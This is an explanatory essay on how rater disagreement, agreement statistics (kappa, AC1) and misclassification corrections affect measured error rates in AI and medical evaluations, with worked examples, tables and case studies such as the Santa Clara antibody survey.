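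This defence depends on the model, which doesn't suit rare errors well. The model assumes that raters are wrong only when they guess, but a rater who overlooks a faulty step may pass the solution without feeling that they are guessing. The model's "true reliability" also differs from the quantity that matters for an error rate. Raters who guess 5% of the time have a sensitivity and specificity of 97.5%, and their true reliability is 0.95. If 5% of the items are errors, about a third of these raters' flags will still be wrong. Their kappa of about 0.64 reflects this problem better than their true reliability does.

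Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, argue that AC1 should be expected to come closer to the true value in the simulation, because Gwet defined that value within the framework that produced AC1. They also show that 2p(1 − p) is the rate at which two unrelated raters would *disagree*. For a fixed percent agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the labels become more lopsided, while kappa falls. In one example, two raters each say "yes" to 90% of items and never both say "no" to the same item. They agree on 80% of items, the lowest figure possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

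In the worked case, two people who flag 5% of items at random would have an AC1 of 0.89, against 0.92 for the actual raters, so someone who doesn't read the items can get nearly all of the score. Kappa is 0 for the random pair and 0.27 for the actual one. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) contrasts Gwet's view with an older defence of kappa along these lines. Kraemer and colleagues remarked in 2002 that high reliability is well known to be hard to achieve when the subjects are very alike. When errors are rare, there is little real variation between items, and even a small amount of noise in the labels can outweigh it.

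*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, but also warns, following Vach and Gerke, that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what a study estimates. When errors are rare, the added stability is of little use if AC1 hardly changes with whether raters recognise the same errors. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, found that AC1 stayed close to percent agreement, even when kappa was 0 and AC1 was between 0.86 and 0.89. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* found the same closeness when all the agreement was on one label. AC1 therefore adds little for a reader who already has the percent agreement.

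Recent AI papers nevertheless use the paradox as a reason to disregard a low kappa. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two people checked the output of an automated system that collects reports of AI harms from social media, and judged most of it correct. Kappa was 0.000 in subsets where one of them gave every item the same label, and the paper relies on AC1 and percent agreement to conclude that reliability was strong. But if that label was "correct", those subsets contain no item that both people marked wrong. Neither the zero kappa nor the high AC1 shows how well the pair would agree on a set with more mistakes.

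In *Exposía*, Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues (2026) had pairs of instructors grade student reviews on 24 criteria. Average agreement, weighted by how far apart the grades were, was 0.89, and alpha was 0.13. They consider weighted agreement more informative because over 90% of the grades on some criteria were the same. It is a reasonable measure of how often another instructor would give a student a similar grade, but it would be a poor basis for trusting the few low grades.

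### Agreement in the math study

Uesato and colleagues' study of math solutions reports rater agreement on two labelling tasks. For the solutions used to calculate trace error rates, raters agreed 87% of the time on whether a solution was entirely correct, with a kappa of 0.34. For the training data, where they had to identify the first incorrect step, they agreed 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915.

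Most of the difference between the kappas comes from how often raters would agree by chance on each task. A solution in the training data had about six steps, and raters could also answer that none was wrong, so two raters would seldom choose the same answer by chance. The reported figures imply a chance agreement of about 6%. On the yes/no task, where most solutions pass, it was about 80%. The raters could have been equally careful on both tasks and still produced very different kappas.

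Percent agreement is the better comparison here, and it suggests that the second task was harder. Agreement was lower on the yes/no question, even though naming an exact step leaves more room to differ. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong final answer often contains a clear-cut mistake, but when the final answer is right, judging whether a step is wrong can be subtle. Removing 4 of the 21 raters also raised the training figure. Those four had agreed with others on fewer than 75% of the solutions that two people labelled. The group computed the 92% on the same solutions it had used to decide whom to remove, but expected little bias because most raters agreed with others either often or rarely.

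The overall kappa of 0.34 covers ten models with very different error rates. We can calculate agreement for each model from the published ranges if we assume that both raters flagged equally often. We call the lower end of a range *q* and the average *m*.

| Model | Average of raters | Percent agreement | Positive agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT+ORM-RL | 3.4% | 93% | 0% | −0.04 | 0.93 |
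| SFT+PRM-RL | 3.8% | 93% | 13% | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Few-shot+ORM-RL | 5.5% | 94% | 47% | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| SFT | 11.4% | 87% | 42% | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Few-shot+Final-Answer RL | 12.4% | 79% | 17% | 0.05 | 0.74 |

Assuming that the raters flagged equally often has little effect on kappa in the two most important rows. Kappa would be between −0.04 and 0 for the 3.4% model and between 0.35 and 0.37 for the 11.4% model, however unevenly the disputed flags were split between the raters.

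For the 3.4% model, the raters agreed no better on which solutions were faulty than two people flagging at random, yet AC1 is 0.93. This doesn't prove that the flags were worthless, because each rater flagged only about seven solutions, and one shared flag would have raised kappa to about 0.12. Raters with a kappa of 0.27 would share two flags on average in a set this size, but would share none in about one set in eight. The low error rate would also lower kappa even if the raters judged this model as well as the others. But the last row shows that the error rate can't explain everything, because the 12.4% model has a kappa of only 0.05, far below that of the 11.4% model. Its solutions may have been harder to judge, like the one with "2 days in a day", where the arithmetic works but the sentence makes no sense.

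The ranges don't reproduce the study's overall figures. Pooling all ten models with equal weight gives 88.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.24, but the study reports 87% and 0.34. Unequal flagging could raise the pooled kappa to 0.27 at most. The overall figures may cover a somewhat different set of labels, but readers can't check this without the counts.

### The counts a report should print

A report can avoid most of these problems by printing the full table of label pairs for each model: how many items were flagged by both raters, only the first, only the second, and neither. Readers can calculate all five measures and both raters' measured rates from those four counts, but they can't recover the table from any single coefficient. Methods that estimate the raters' accuracy from their pattern of agreement also start from these counts.

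If a pool of raters shares the work, different people may be the "first" and "second" rater on different items. In that case, the report should release the labels with an anonymous code for each rater, because one person can produce most of the flags even when the table is balanced. With three or more labels per item, the report can give the number of items with each combination of labels in place of the table.

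If a report has room for only one agreement figure next to an error rate, positive agreement is the most useful, provided the report also gives the number of flags it is based on. Gwet accepted the need for such measures in *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002), explaining that summary coefficients give only a broad picture and that a question about one category needs a measure restricted to that category. For the model with the 3.4% trace error rate, the report would give 0 matched flags out of 13 or 14.

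## How far can rater mistakes move a measured error rate?

The distance between a measured error rate and the true one depends on the raters' sensitivity and specificity and on the true rate itself, so it can't be determined from agreement statistics.

### False flags put a floor under the rate

The earlier formula for the measured rate adds correct flags on errors to false flags on sound items. Sensitivity minus the false positive rate is J, so collecting the terms that contain the true error rate, *r*, turns the formula into a straight line:

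measured rate = false positive rate + J × r

For the rater in the worked case, the measured rate is 3.0% plus 0.67 times the true rate. A model that never made an error would still get a measured rate of 3.0%. If a developer cut the true rate from 3% to 1%, the measured rate would fall from 5.0% to 3.7%, so removing two thirds of the errors would look like removing about a quarter.

Specificity therefore affects the measured rate far more than sensitivity does here. Losing one percentage point of specificity raises the rate as much as gaining 32 points of sensitivity would.

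The same rater can overstate one model's error rate and understate another's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point where the bias changes direction. For error rates, it is the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate. In the worked case this is 0.03 / 0.33, or 9.1%, so the measured error rate is too high for models with a true rate below 9.1% and too low for models above it.

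### Working back to the true rate

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and explained how to adjust it. Their correction solves the equation above for the true rate:

corrected rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / J

The subtraction removes the flags that a flawless model would have received, and the division makes up for the errors that raters missed. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the correction fails when J is zero, because labels from a rater who is guessing contain no information about the true rate.

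In the worked case, the correction gives (5.0% − 3.0%) / 0.67, or 3.0%, which is the true rate because we used the rater's actual accuracy. The next table corrects the same measured rate of 5.0% under other assumptions about that accuracy.

| Assumed specificity | Sensitivity 50% | Sensitivity 70% | Sensitivity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | −2.3% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 96% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
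| 97% | 4.3% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| 98% | 6.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| 99% | 8.2% | 5.8% | 4.5% |

If the rater's sensitivity is 70%, a team that believes the specificity is 98% will report an error rate of 4.4%, and a team that believes it is 95% will report 0%. Each team would be wrong about the specificity by only one or two percentage points.

The measured rate rules out some of these assumptions. A rater who flags 5% of all items can't flag much more than 5% of the sound ones, so the specificity must be at least about 95%. If the rater also catches 70% of errors, the true rate is between 0% and 7.1%, ignoring chance variation.

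Uesato and colleagues' study of math solutions does not report its raters' sensitivity or specificity, so readers can only try plausible values. The next table assumes a sensitivity of 70%.

| Model | Measured rate | Corrected, specificity 97% | Corrected, specificity 98% | Corrected, specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT+ORM-RL | 3.4% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| SFT+PRM-RL | 3.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
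| Few-shot+ORM-RL | 5.5% | 3.7% | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| SFT | 11.4% | 12.5% | 13.8% | 15.1% |
| Few-shot+Final-Answer RL | 12.4% | 14.0% | 15.3% | 16.5% |

Changing specificity by two percentage points changes the corrected headline rate nearly sixfold, but changes the SFT model's corrected rate by only about a fifth. At a specificity of 96.6%, the corrected headline rate would be zero. The order of the models stays the same in every column only because of the table's assumption that the raters were equally accurate on all of them.

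### Why the interval is so wide

The *standard error* of an estimate is the typical size of its chance variation. For the measured rate in the worked case, it is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or 1.5 percentage points. The correction divides the measured rate by J, so it also divides the standard error by J, raising it to 2.3 points.

A perfect rater could match that precision with about 55 items instead of 200. That ratio, 0.27, is also the kappa between two raters like the one in the worked case, because the same formula gives both numbers. If two raters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, kappa is therefore the share of the sample size that remains after allowing for noise in one rater's labels.

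That calculation assumes the rater's accuracy is known. Researchers usually have to estimate it from a *validation set*, a group of items whose true status they treat as known, and that estimate adds uncertainty. In 2014, Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel proposed an interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the validation set and the sample being measured. Lee and colleagues use it for automated judges, and the same arithmetic applies to human raters.

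Suppose a rater judges *n* items, and the validation set contains *E* errors and *S* sound items. For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. The first step pulls each observed proportion slightly towards one half, which makes the interval more reliable when counts are small:

m′ = (items flagged + z²/2) / (n + z²)

sens′ = (verified errors flagged + 1) / (E + 2)

spec′ = (verified sound items passed + 1) / (S + 2)

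The Rogan-Gladen correction then gives an adjusted estimate, with J′ = sens′ + spec′ − 1:

r′ = (m′ + spec′ − 1) / J′

Three terms measure the uncertainty from the sample of outputs (A), the estimate of sensitivity (B) and the estimate of specificity (C):

A = m′(1 − m′) / (n + z²)

B = r′² × sens′(1 − sens′) / (E + 2)

C = (1 − r′)² × spec′(1 − spec′) / (S + 2)

A small shift, *d*, moves the centre of the interval to improve its coverage:

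d = 2z² × [r′ × sens′(1 − sens′) / (E + 2) − (1 − r′) × spec′(1 − spec′) / (S + 2)]

interval = r′ + d ± z × √(A + B + C) / J′

Any part of the interval below 0% or above 100% is cut off.

Suppose the rater in the worked case catches 70 of 100 verified errors and passes 97 of 100 verified sound items. Then A is 0.00027, B is 0.000002 and C is 0.00035. More than half the uncertainty comes from specificity and less than 1% from sensitivity, because B contains the square of the error rate, which is tiny, while C contains the square of the share of sound items, which is close to 1. The interval runs from 0% to 10.1%.

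The next table shows the interval for larger samples, with the same observed accuracy and the same measured rate of 5.0%.

| Items judged | Verified errors | Verified sound items | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 0% to 10.1% |
| 200 | 100 | 1,000 | 0% to 9.3% |
| 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 0% to 9.2% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 0% to 7.3% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0% to 7.3% |
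| 2,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.9% to 5.2% |

With 200 judged items, the interval for the model's error rate includes zero however precisely the team knows the rater's error rates. Even if the rater's specificity is exactly 97% and the model never makes an error, the rater will flag 10 or more of the 200 items in about 8% of samples.

With 2,000 judged items, adding 900 verified errors to the validation set makes no visible difference to the confidence interval for the corrected rate, but adding 900 verified sound items narrows it enough to exclude zero. A small false positive rate is hard to estimate precisely because false flags are rare. Among 100 verified sound items, the rater will flag three on average, but about a fifth of such sets will have one false flag or none, and nearly as many will have five or more. One false flag would imply a specificity of 99% and a corrected rate of 5.8%, while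 five would imply a corrected rate of zero. Estimating this false positive rate to within half a percentage point takes about 4,500 verified sound items.

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example with numbers close to those of the worked case. In a study of pregnant people in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests were positive, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and was negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About four fifths of its variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. If all 32 had tested negative, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%, and if only 30 had, it would have been below zero.

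### Rates below zero

The corrected rate is negative whenever the measured rate is lower than the rater's false positive rate. In the worked case, that means the rater flags five or fewer of the 200 items, which happens in about 6% of samples even if the team knows the rater's accuracy exactly. If the model never erred, it would happen in 44% of samples.

Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. That is sensible for a single result, but a team that averages many such results will overestimate the true rate, because the negative estimates no longer offset the high ones.

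A Bayesian analysis avoids impossible values by treating the true rate, sensitivity and specificity as unknown numbers between 0 and 1. It assigns each a *prior* (a distribution that expresses what the analyst assumes before seeing the data) and updates all three from the counts. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) tested this approach on about a million simulated data sets in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. The Bayesian intervals and those of Lang and Reiczigel contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Four older kinds of interval did so much less often, and three of them treat the test's accuracy as known. However, the simulated prevalences were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and only about one in 20 was below 5%, so the results are weaker evidence about rare errors than the size of the simulation suggests.

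A negative corrected rate can also mean that the accuracy figures are wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) had four language models recommend films and used an automated judge to check whether each title was in a catalogue. The measured rates of titles outside the catalogue were 0.6% to 2.7%. Three of the four corrected rates were negative, so Ravikumar kept the uncorrected ones as the main result. Ravikumar attributes the negative rates to the validation set, which had only three titles from outside the catalogue. But the paper's published figures imply that the judge also rejected one of 40 titles that were in the catalogue. That one mistake puts the false positive rate at 2.5%, which is higher than three of the four measured rates and enough to make their corrected rates negative.

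### The Santa Clara antibody survey

A dispute early in the COVID-19 pandemic shows how much an estimate can depend on specificity. In April 2020, Eran Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus, and 50 tests (1.5%) were positive. After adjusting for demographics and test accuracy, the team estimated in its first paper that 2.5% to 4.2% of the county's residents had been infected, or 50 to 85 times the number of reported cases. This implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, while estimates from other outbreaks were 0.5% to 1%.

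In the main validation data, the test had wrongly flagged 2 of 401 samples known to be negative, which suggests a specificity of 99.5%. At that specificity, about 17 of the 50 positive results would be false, and at 98.5% all 50 could be. A test with a specificity of 98.5% would wrongly flag two or fewer of 401 samples about 6% of the time, so these data were only modest evidence against a specificity that low. Johns Hopkins' review, *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, noted that the team's highest estimate came from its own small validation, which had found no false positives.

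Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the data without the demographic adjustment. Their 95% interval for the infection rate was 0% to 1.8%, so false positives could account for the entire result.

The survey team then revised its paper and pooled 13 studies of the test's specificity and three of its sensitivity. The studies differed from one another by more than chance would explain, so pooling made the test's accuracy look more certain than it was. Gelman and Carpenter therefore used a *hierarchical model*, which lets accuracy vary from study to study and estimates how much it varies. With weak assumptions about that variation, the interval for the infection rate was 0% to 16%. It reached 16% because three studies of sensitivity were too few to rule out that the test had missed most infections in this survey. When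 Gelman and Carpenter assumed that accuracy varied only moderately, the interval narrowed to 0.1% to 2.1%. Gelman's earlier blog post, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), gave a similar interval of 0.3% to 2.4%, compared with the team's 0.7% to 1.8%. Gelman's interval was wider mostly because he let accuracy vary between laboratories.

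None of this showed that the infection rate was close to zero. Gelman and Carpenter said the data were compatible both with hardly any infections and with the team's original claims. The team's final version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), kept the corrected rate of 1.2%, or 2.8% after weighting for demographics, and concluded that infections far outnumbered the roughly 1,200 confirmed cases. That conclusion may well be right, but the survey alone is weak evidence for it. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* found that the probability that a person's positive result was correct could be almost anything from 0 to 1.

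Raters are probably no more consistent than a manufactured test. Their thresholds for calling something an error shift with feedback and with how often they see errors, so a specificity measured on one project may be off by one or two percentage points on the next. That difference is enough to move a corrected rate of 3% to zero.

### Signs of psychosis in one message in 10,000

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 concern much rarer events. The company reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. Even a detection system with 99.99% specificity would wrongly flag one in 10,000 ordinary messages, and those false flags alone would produce the 0.01% figure. A team would have to check about 10,000 ordinary messages, on average, to find one such mistake.

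OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases. But the announcement gives no sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders can't correct the figures or put an interval around them. The clinicians' agreement figures don't help, because judging the model's responses is a different task from spotting symptoms in users.

The true rates could be higher or lower than the published ones. OpenAI called the published rates initial estimates that may change materially as its definitions and methods develop, and warned that later measurements may not be comparable. If a later report gave 0.05% of users instead of 0.07%, the whole drop could come from two fewer false flags per 10,000 users.

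OpenAI also tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to produce undesired responses. Failures are more common in these conversations, so a few false flags distort the measured rate less. The rates are useful for comparing models, but OpenAI notes that they don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use.

### When to leave the rate uncorrected

Correcting for rater mistakes removes bias but adds chance variation, which sometimes outweighs the bias removed. *Does It Always Help to Adjust for Misclassification of a Binary Outcome* (2005) demonstrated this for a related problem, estimating how strongly a risk factor is linked to an outcome recorded with mistakes. In simulations based on farm injury data, the adjusted estimates could be further from the truth overall than the unadjusted ones.

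Correction can also make the estimate worse in the worked case. The measured rate is typically off by 2.5 points, counting both bias and chance (the square root of the average squared error). If the team estimates the rater's accuracy from 100 verified errors and 100 verified sound items, the corrected rate is typically off by 3.4 points, or 2.9 if the team replaces negative estimates with zero. With 1,000 verified sound items, the typical error falls to 2.4 points, barely better than the uncorrected rate. Correction is clearly worthwhile once the team has also judged 2,000 items, reducing the typical error from 2.1 points to 1.1.

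A large validation set doesn't help if it represents the wrong items or raters. Flor and colleagues warn that a correction can be very misleading when the accuracy figures are not valid for the study. They suggest that analysts who get an impossible result may do better to leave the rate uncorrected until they have checked those figures. In their example, a survey of *Helicobacter* infection in Australia reported only uncorrected rates, and correcting them would have given negative rates for two age groups.

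A team with only a rough idea of its raters' accuracy can correct the measured rate using a range of accuracy values. *From Alarms to Probabilities* (2026) does this for reviewers of industrial machine alarms. In a blind test on the hardest recordings, the reviewers' false positive rate was 58%. The paper assumes a false positive rate of 5% to 10% for groups of easy recordings and 15% to 30% for groups with many hard ones, and corrects each group separately. In the worked case, a team that believed its rater's specificity was between 96% and 98% could report a measured rate of 5.0% and a corrected rate between 1.5% and 4.4%. That range reflects only the uncertainty about specificity and would be wider if it also included the uncertainty from judging just 200 items.

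## What happens when disputed items are dropped or votes are counted?

Correcting a measured error rate requires estimates of the raters' sensitivity and specificity, which many teams don't have. A common alternative is to discard some labels or merge several into one before calculating the rate. These choices can change an error rate by more than most differences between models.

### Four practices that estimate different things

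A team can delete all the labels from raters who seem careless. Every item that still has a label stays in the sample, so the result still describes the model's output as a whole, but the raters' average sensitivity and specificity have changed. If the team judges reliability by how often a rater agrees with colleagues, it may also have changed whose opinions the result reflects.

Removing ambiguous items means the result applies only to items with a clear status. Sometimes this loses no information, because the removed items are broken and have no status to measure. *UrduMMLU* (2026), a set of exam questions in Urdu, started with 17,565 questions and dropped 3,106. Many of the dropped questions had text garbled by a scanner or answer options that made no sense.

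But 51.9% of the dropped questions were removed because people disagreed about the answer. This is *agreement filtering*, which means dropping either items on which raters disagree or raters who often disagree with others. It differs from removing ambiguous items, because a disputed item can have a definite status that one rater missed. The practice is common in work on harmful language. For its final test set, *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025) kept only sentences that all its reviewers agreed on, and *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) describes an earlier set of Algerian YouTube comments built the same way.

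A voting rule keeps every item and merges each item's labels into one. The panel then acts like a single new rater, with its own sensitivity and specificity. Where people differ in their values, a vote also changes what the error rate measures. Suppose one person in ten would object to each of a chatbot's replies. The average rater's error rate is 10%, but a majority vote of three people gives 2.8%, and a very large panel gives almost zero. For tasks with no objective answer, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, therefore recommend scoring against one rater at a time and averaging the scores. When an objective answer exists but nobody knows it, they prove that no panel size guarantees the same score as the true labels would give. A panel of three can rank two systems in the wrong order when a single rater would rank them correctly.

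### Seven error rates from the same raters

In the worked case, the measured rate varies widely depending on what the team does with the raters' labels, even though the true rate is always 3%.

| Rule for counting an item as an error | Errors counted | Sound items counted | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater flags it | 70% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Both of two flag it | 49% | 0.09% | 1.6% |
| Either of two flags it | 91% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
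| Both flag it, disputed items dropped | 84% of those kept | 0.10% of those kept | 1.7% |
| Majority of three flag it | 78% | 0.26% | 2.6% |
| Any of three flags it | 97% | 8.7% | 11.4% |
| All three flag it | 34% | 0.003% | 1.0% |

The share of items that both raters flag is, as before,

0.03 × 0.70² + 0.97 × 0.03² = 0.0147 + 0.0009 = 1.6%

Dropping disputed items leaves the same double flags on top of the fraction but shrinks the total underneath. Both raters pass an item with probability 0.03 × 0.30² + 0.97 × 0.97², or 0.915, so the rate is

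0.0156 / (0.0156 + 0.9154) = 1.7%

A majority vote among three raters catches an error when two or all three flag it, which has a probability of 0.70³ + 3 × 0.70² × 0.30, or 78.4%. The probability that a majority flags a sound item, calculated the same way, is 0.26%. The measured error rate is then 0.03 × 0.784 + 0.97 × 0.0026, or 2.6%.

Filtering removes about 14 of the 200 items. Two or three of those are errors, which is about 42% of the six errors in the whole sample. Disputed items are errors 18% of the time, six times the overall rate. The remaining items have very good labels but no longer represent the model's output. Their true error rate is 1.9%, so even a perfect judge of the filtered set would report a figure well below the overall rate of 3%.

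Some teams describe the strict rules as cautious. *Tiny Moves* (2026), which compares an automated judge with two people, counts an error only when both people flag it, and calls this a "conservative" reference. The rule is cautious about attributing errors to a model, but it is lenient when a developer wants to show that the model is safe, because it leaves out about half the errors in the worked case.

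The majority of three comes closest to the true rate because it removes nearly all the false flags while still catching most errors. It isn't exact, and the shortfall grows when errors are more common (a true rate of 10% would give 8.1%). Averaging the raters' separate rates leaves the expected rate at 5.0% however many raters there are. Averaging suits contested judgements, where each label counts as an opinion, but it doesn't remove false flags when the errors are matters of fact.

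### When the subtle errors go first

All of these figures assume each rater is equally likely to catch any error. Suppose instead that half the errors are obvious and each rater catches 95% of them, while the other half are subtle and each rater catches 45%. Average sensitivity is still 70%, so one rater still reports 5.0%.

Two raters now disagree about half of the subtle errors but only a tenth of the obvious ones. When the team drops disputed items, 84% of the errors it loses are subtle. After filtering, the error rate is 1.9%, and obvious errors account for nearly four fifths of it.

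This matters most when the team uses the rate to track progress. If the team eliminates half of the obvious errors, the true rate falls from 3% to 2.25% and the filtered rate falls from 1.9% to 1.1%. If it eliminates half of the subtle errors instead, the true rate falls by the same amount, but the filtered rate falls only to 1.7%. A team that relied on the filtered rate would therefore learn to prioritize errors that people already notice over subtle ones.

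Larger panels don't solve the problem either. With the mix of obvious and subtle errors, majority voting gives an error rate of 2.4% with three raters and 2.1% with nine, and the rate approaches 1.5% as the panel grows. If every error were equally hard to catch, nine raters would give 2.7%, and larger panels would approach the true 3%. Extra votes don't help when each rater will probably miss the error, as with the rare blood cells in Epping and colleagues' study.

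Raters can also share false flags. If a badly worded guideline led every rater to flag the same 3% of sound items, both the two-rater vote and the filtered set would give 4.4%, above the true rate. We therefore can't assume that requiring agreement makes a rate too low, because it doesn't remove mistakes the raters share.

Automated judges often make the same mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 language models judged how the sentences in each pair relate. On three test sets, all 32 disagreed with the human reference label on 38, 8 and 4 items. Independent mistakes would have produced far fewer than one such item per set. The majority vote beat the best single model on only one of the three sets. These shared disagreements could come from hard items, or perhaps from wrong reference labels, but voting doesn't remove them in either case.

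### How much published results change

The clearest evidence on rates comes from chest X-rays. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 X-rays that five radiologists had each labelled for several findings. It reports the share of positive X-rays at each level of agreement, so we can see how keeping only the unanimous ones would change that share.

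| Finding | Unanimous X-rays | Positive among all 500 (majority vote) | Positive among unanimous ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 162 | 30.2% | 3.7% |
| Lung opacity | 269 | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 345 | 52.2% | 45.8% |

Dropping disputed items would leave the rate of lung opacity unchanged but cut the rate of enlarged hearts by a factor of eight, so no single correction factor could fix both rates. The rate of enlarged hearts would fall because the radiologists seldom all agreed that a heart was enlarged, though they often agreed that one wasn't. The measured rate of an error that is a matter of degree, such as a slightly misleading answer, would probably also fall sharply.

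Elangovan and colleagues nevertheless make a good case for looking at high-agreement items separately. Three other radiologists matched the majority label about 95% of the time when the original five were unanimous, and 63% of the time when they had split three to two. On unanimous X-rays, these three radiologists far outperformed Gemini 3 at spotting support devices, scoring 0.98 against 0.76 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. On the three-to-two X-rays, unreliable labels hid this large difference in ability, and the radiologists scored 0.72 against the model's 0.75. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results at each level of agreement, which preserves this comparison and keeps the disputed X-rays in the results.

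Dropping items can also change the conclusion of an experiment. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without advice from an imperfect AI system. A panel led by a radiologist later graded 23 of the images as doubtful, between healthy and diseased. With the dataset's original labels left unchanged, dropping those images cut the share of decisions in which students accepted wrong advice from 15.6% to 11.4%. The advice raised the odds of a correct answer by a statistically significant 23% on all 50 images, but by a non-significant 14% on the remaining 27.

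Having fewer images explains some of that loss of significance, but seeing the AI's answer also improved accuracy more on the doubtful images (7.7 percentage points) than on the others (2.5 points). This small study doesn't show which figure is the real benefit, because "correct" on a doubtful image may only mean matching the label the AI was trained to reproduce. The panel members also agreed little with one another (a kappa of 0.18 on the five-grade scale), so a different panel might have dropped different images.

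Dropping disputed items can raise or lower a system's measured agreement with human raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely GPT-4's ratings of commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to code changes, matched the median of six human ratings. On how well a message described the change, alpha rose from 0.41 for all messages to 0.87 for those with unanimous human ratings, which were only 8.5% of the total. On how well it explained the reason for the change, alpha fell from 0.75 to 0.58. The unanimous ratings there were lopsided, which lowers alpha just as it lowers kappa.

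He and colleagues also found that the opposite practice, selecting disputed items for study, can mislead. GPT-4-turbo seemed to judge contested code summaries better than people did. But when a human rater took the model's place, that person seemed to beat the other two raters by a similar margin. The summaries had been selected because those two raters disagreed on them, which made any other rater look good by comparison.

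The same circularity makes agreement figures meaningless after filtering. *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026) had nine assessors rate 253 subject lines written by language models for mental health applications. It dropped the lines with the least agreement until alpha reached 0.70, which left 137 lines. Because the filtering stopped at 0.70, that figure doesn't estimate agreement on new subject lines. The filtering also removed more lines from some rating categories than from others, which changed the distribution of ratings.

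### Which raters an agreement check removes

When errors are rare, agreement is a poor test of diligence, so removing raters for low agreement is not necessarily safer than removing disputed items. Someone who passes every item without reading it will agree with a worked-case rater on 95% of items, while two worked-case raters will agree with each other on only 93%. A cut-off at 94% would therefore tend to remove the worked-case raters and keep the one who reads nothing. Even a perfect rater would agree with a worked-case rater on only 96% of items, too close to 95% to distinguish the perfect rater from the one who reads nothing on a sample of 200 items.

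Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested such checks on the smaller DICES set of chatbot conversations and on a survey of 207 crowd workers. Earlier researchers had identified careless raters in both datasets. Fleisig and colleagues ranked raters by apparent reliability using three common methods, including average kappa with other raters, and removed the lowest-ranked ones step by step.

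The methods worked best when they removed only the bottom 2% to 4% of raters, and on the survey none did better than removing nobody. When they removed more than about 5%, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine raters, because the methods were discarding people with minority opinions. Most careless raters gave labels that looked like anyone else's. Those who stood out usually repeated the same answer, a pattern that methods designed to catch random clicking often miss.

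Statistical models may work better than dropping disputed items or counting votes. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates separate answers for different groups of raters, and in simulations it could distinguish a group's consistent disagreement from careless labelling. However, it overestimated disagreement when there was very little, and sometimes an item had too few minority raters to make this distinction. It is safer to identify careless raters using evidence that doesn't depend on their opinions, such as impossibly fast answers or failures on test items with known labels. The test items need to include errors, because otherwise a rater who passes everything would get a perfect score.

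### Training data and evaluation data

Uesato and colleagues treated the training and evaluation labels in their math study differently. For the training data, they discarded the labels from the four raters with less than 75% agreement. This removed 21% of the labels and reduced the number of problems from 675 to 530. They also dropped problems that raters had flagged as ambiguous. For the evaluation, they kept both labels on every solution and reported the resulting range.

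A training set doesn't have to be representative, because nobody treats its share of errors as a finding. The group had already chosen only problems that an earlier model got wrong, since these were more useful for teaching a reward model to recognise mistakes. Leaving out a label loses a little data, which does less harm than teaching the model something false with a wrong one. The group also checked the disagreements and found that the four raters had typically made mistakes, which is better evidence against them than the 75% threshold alone.

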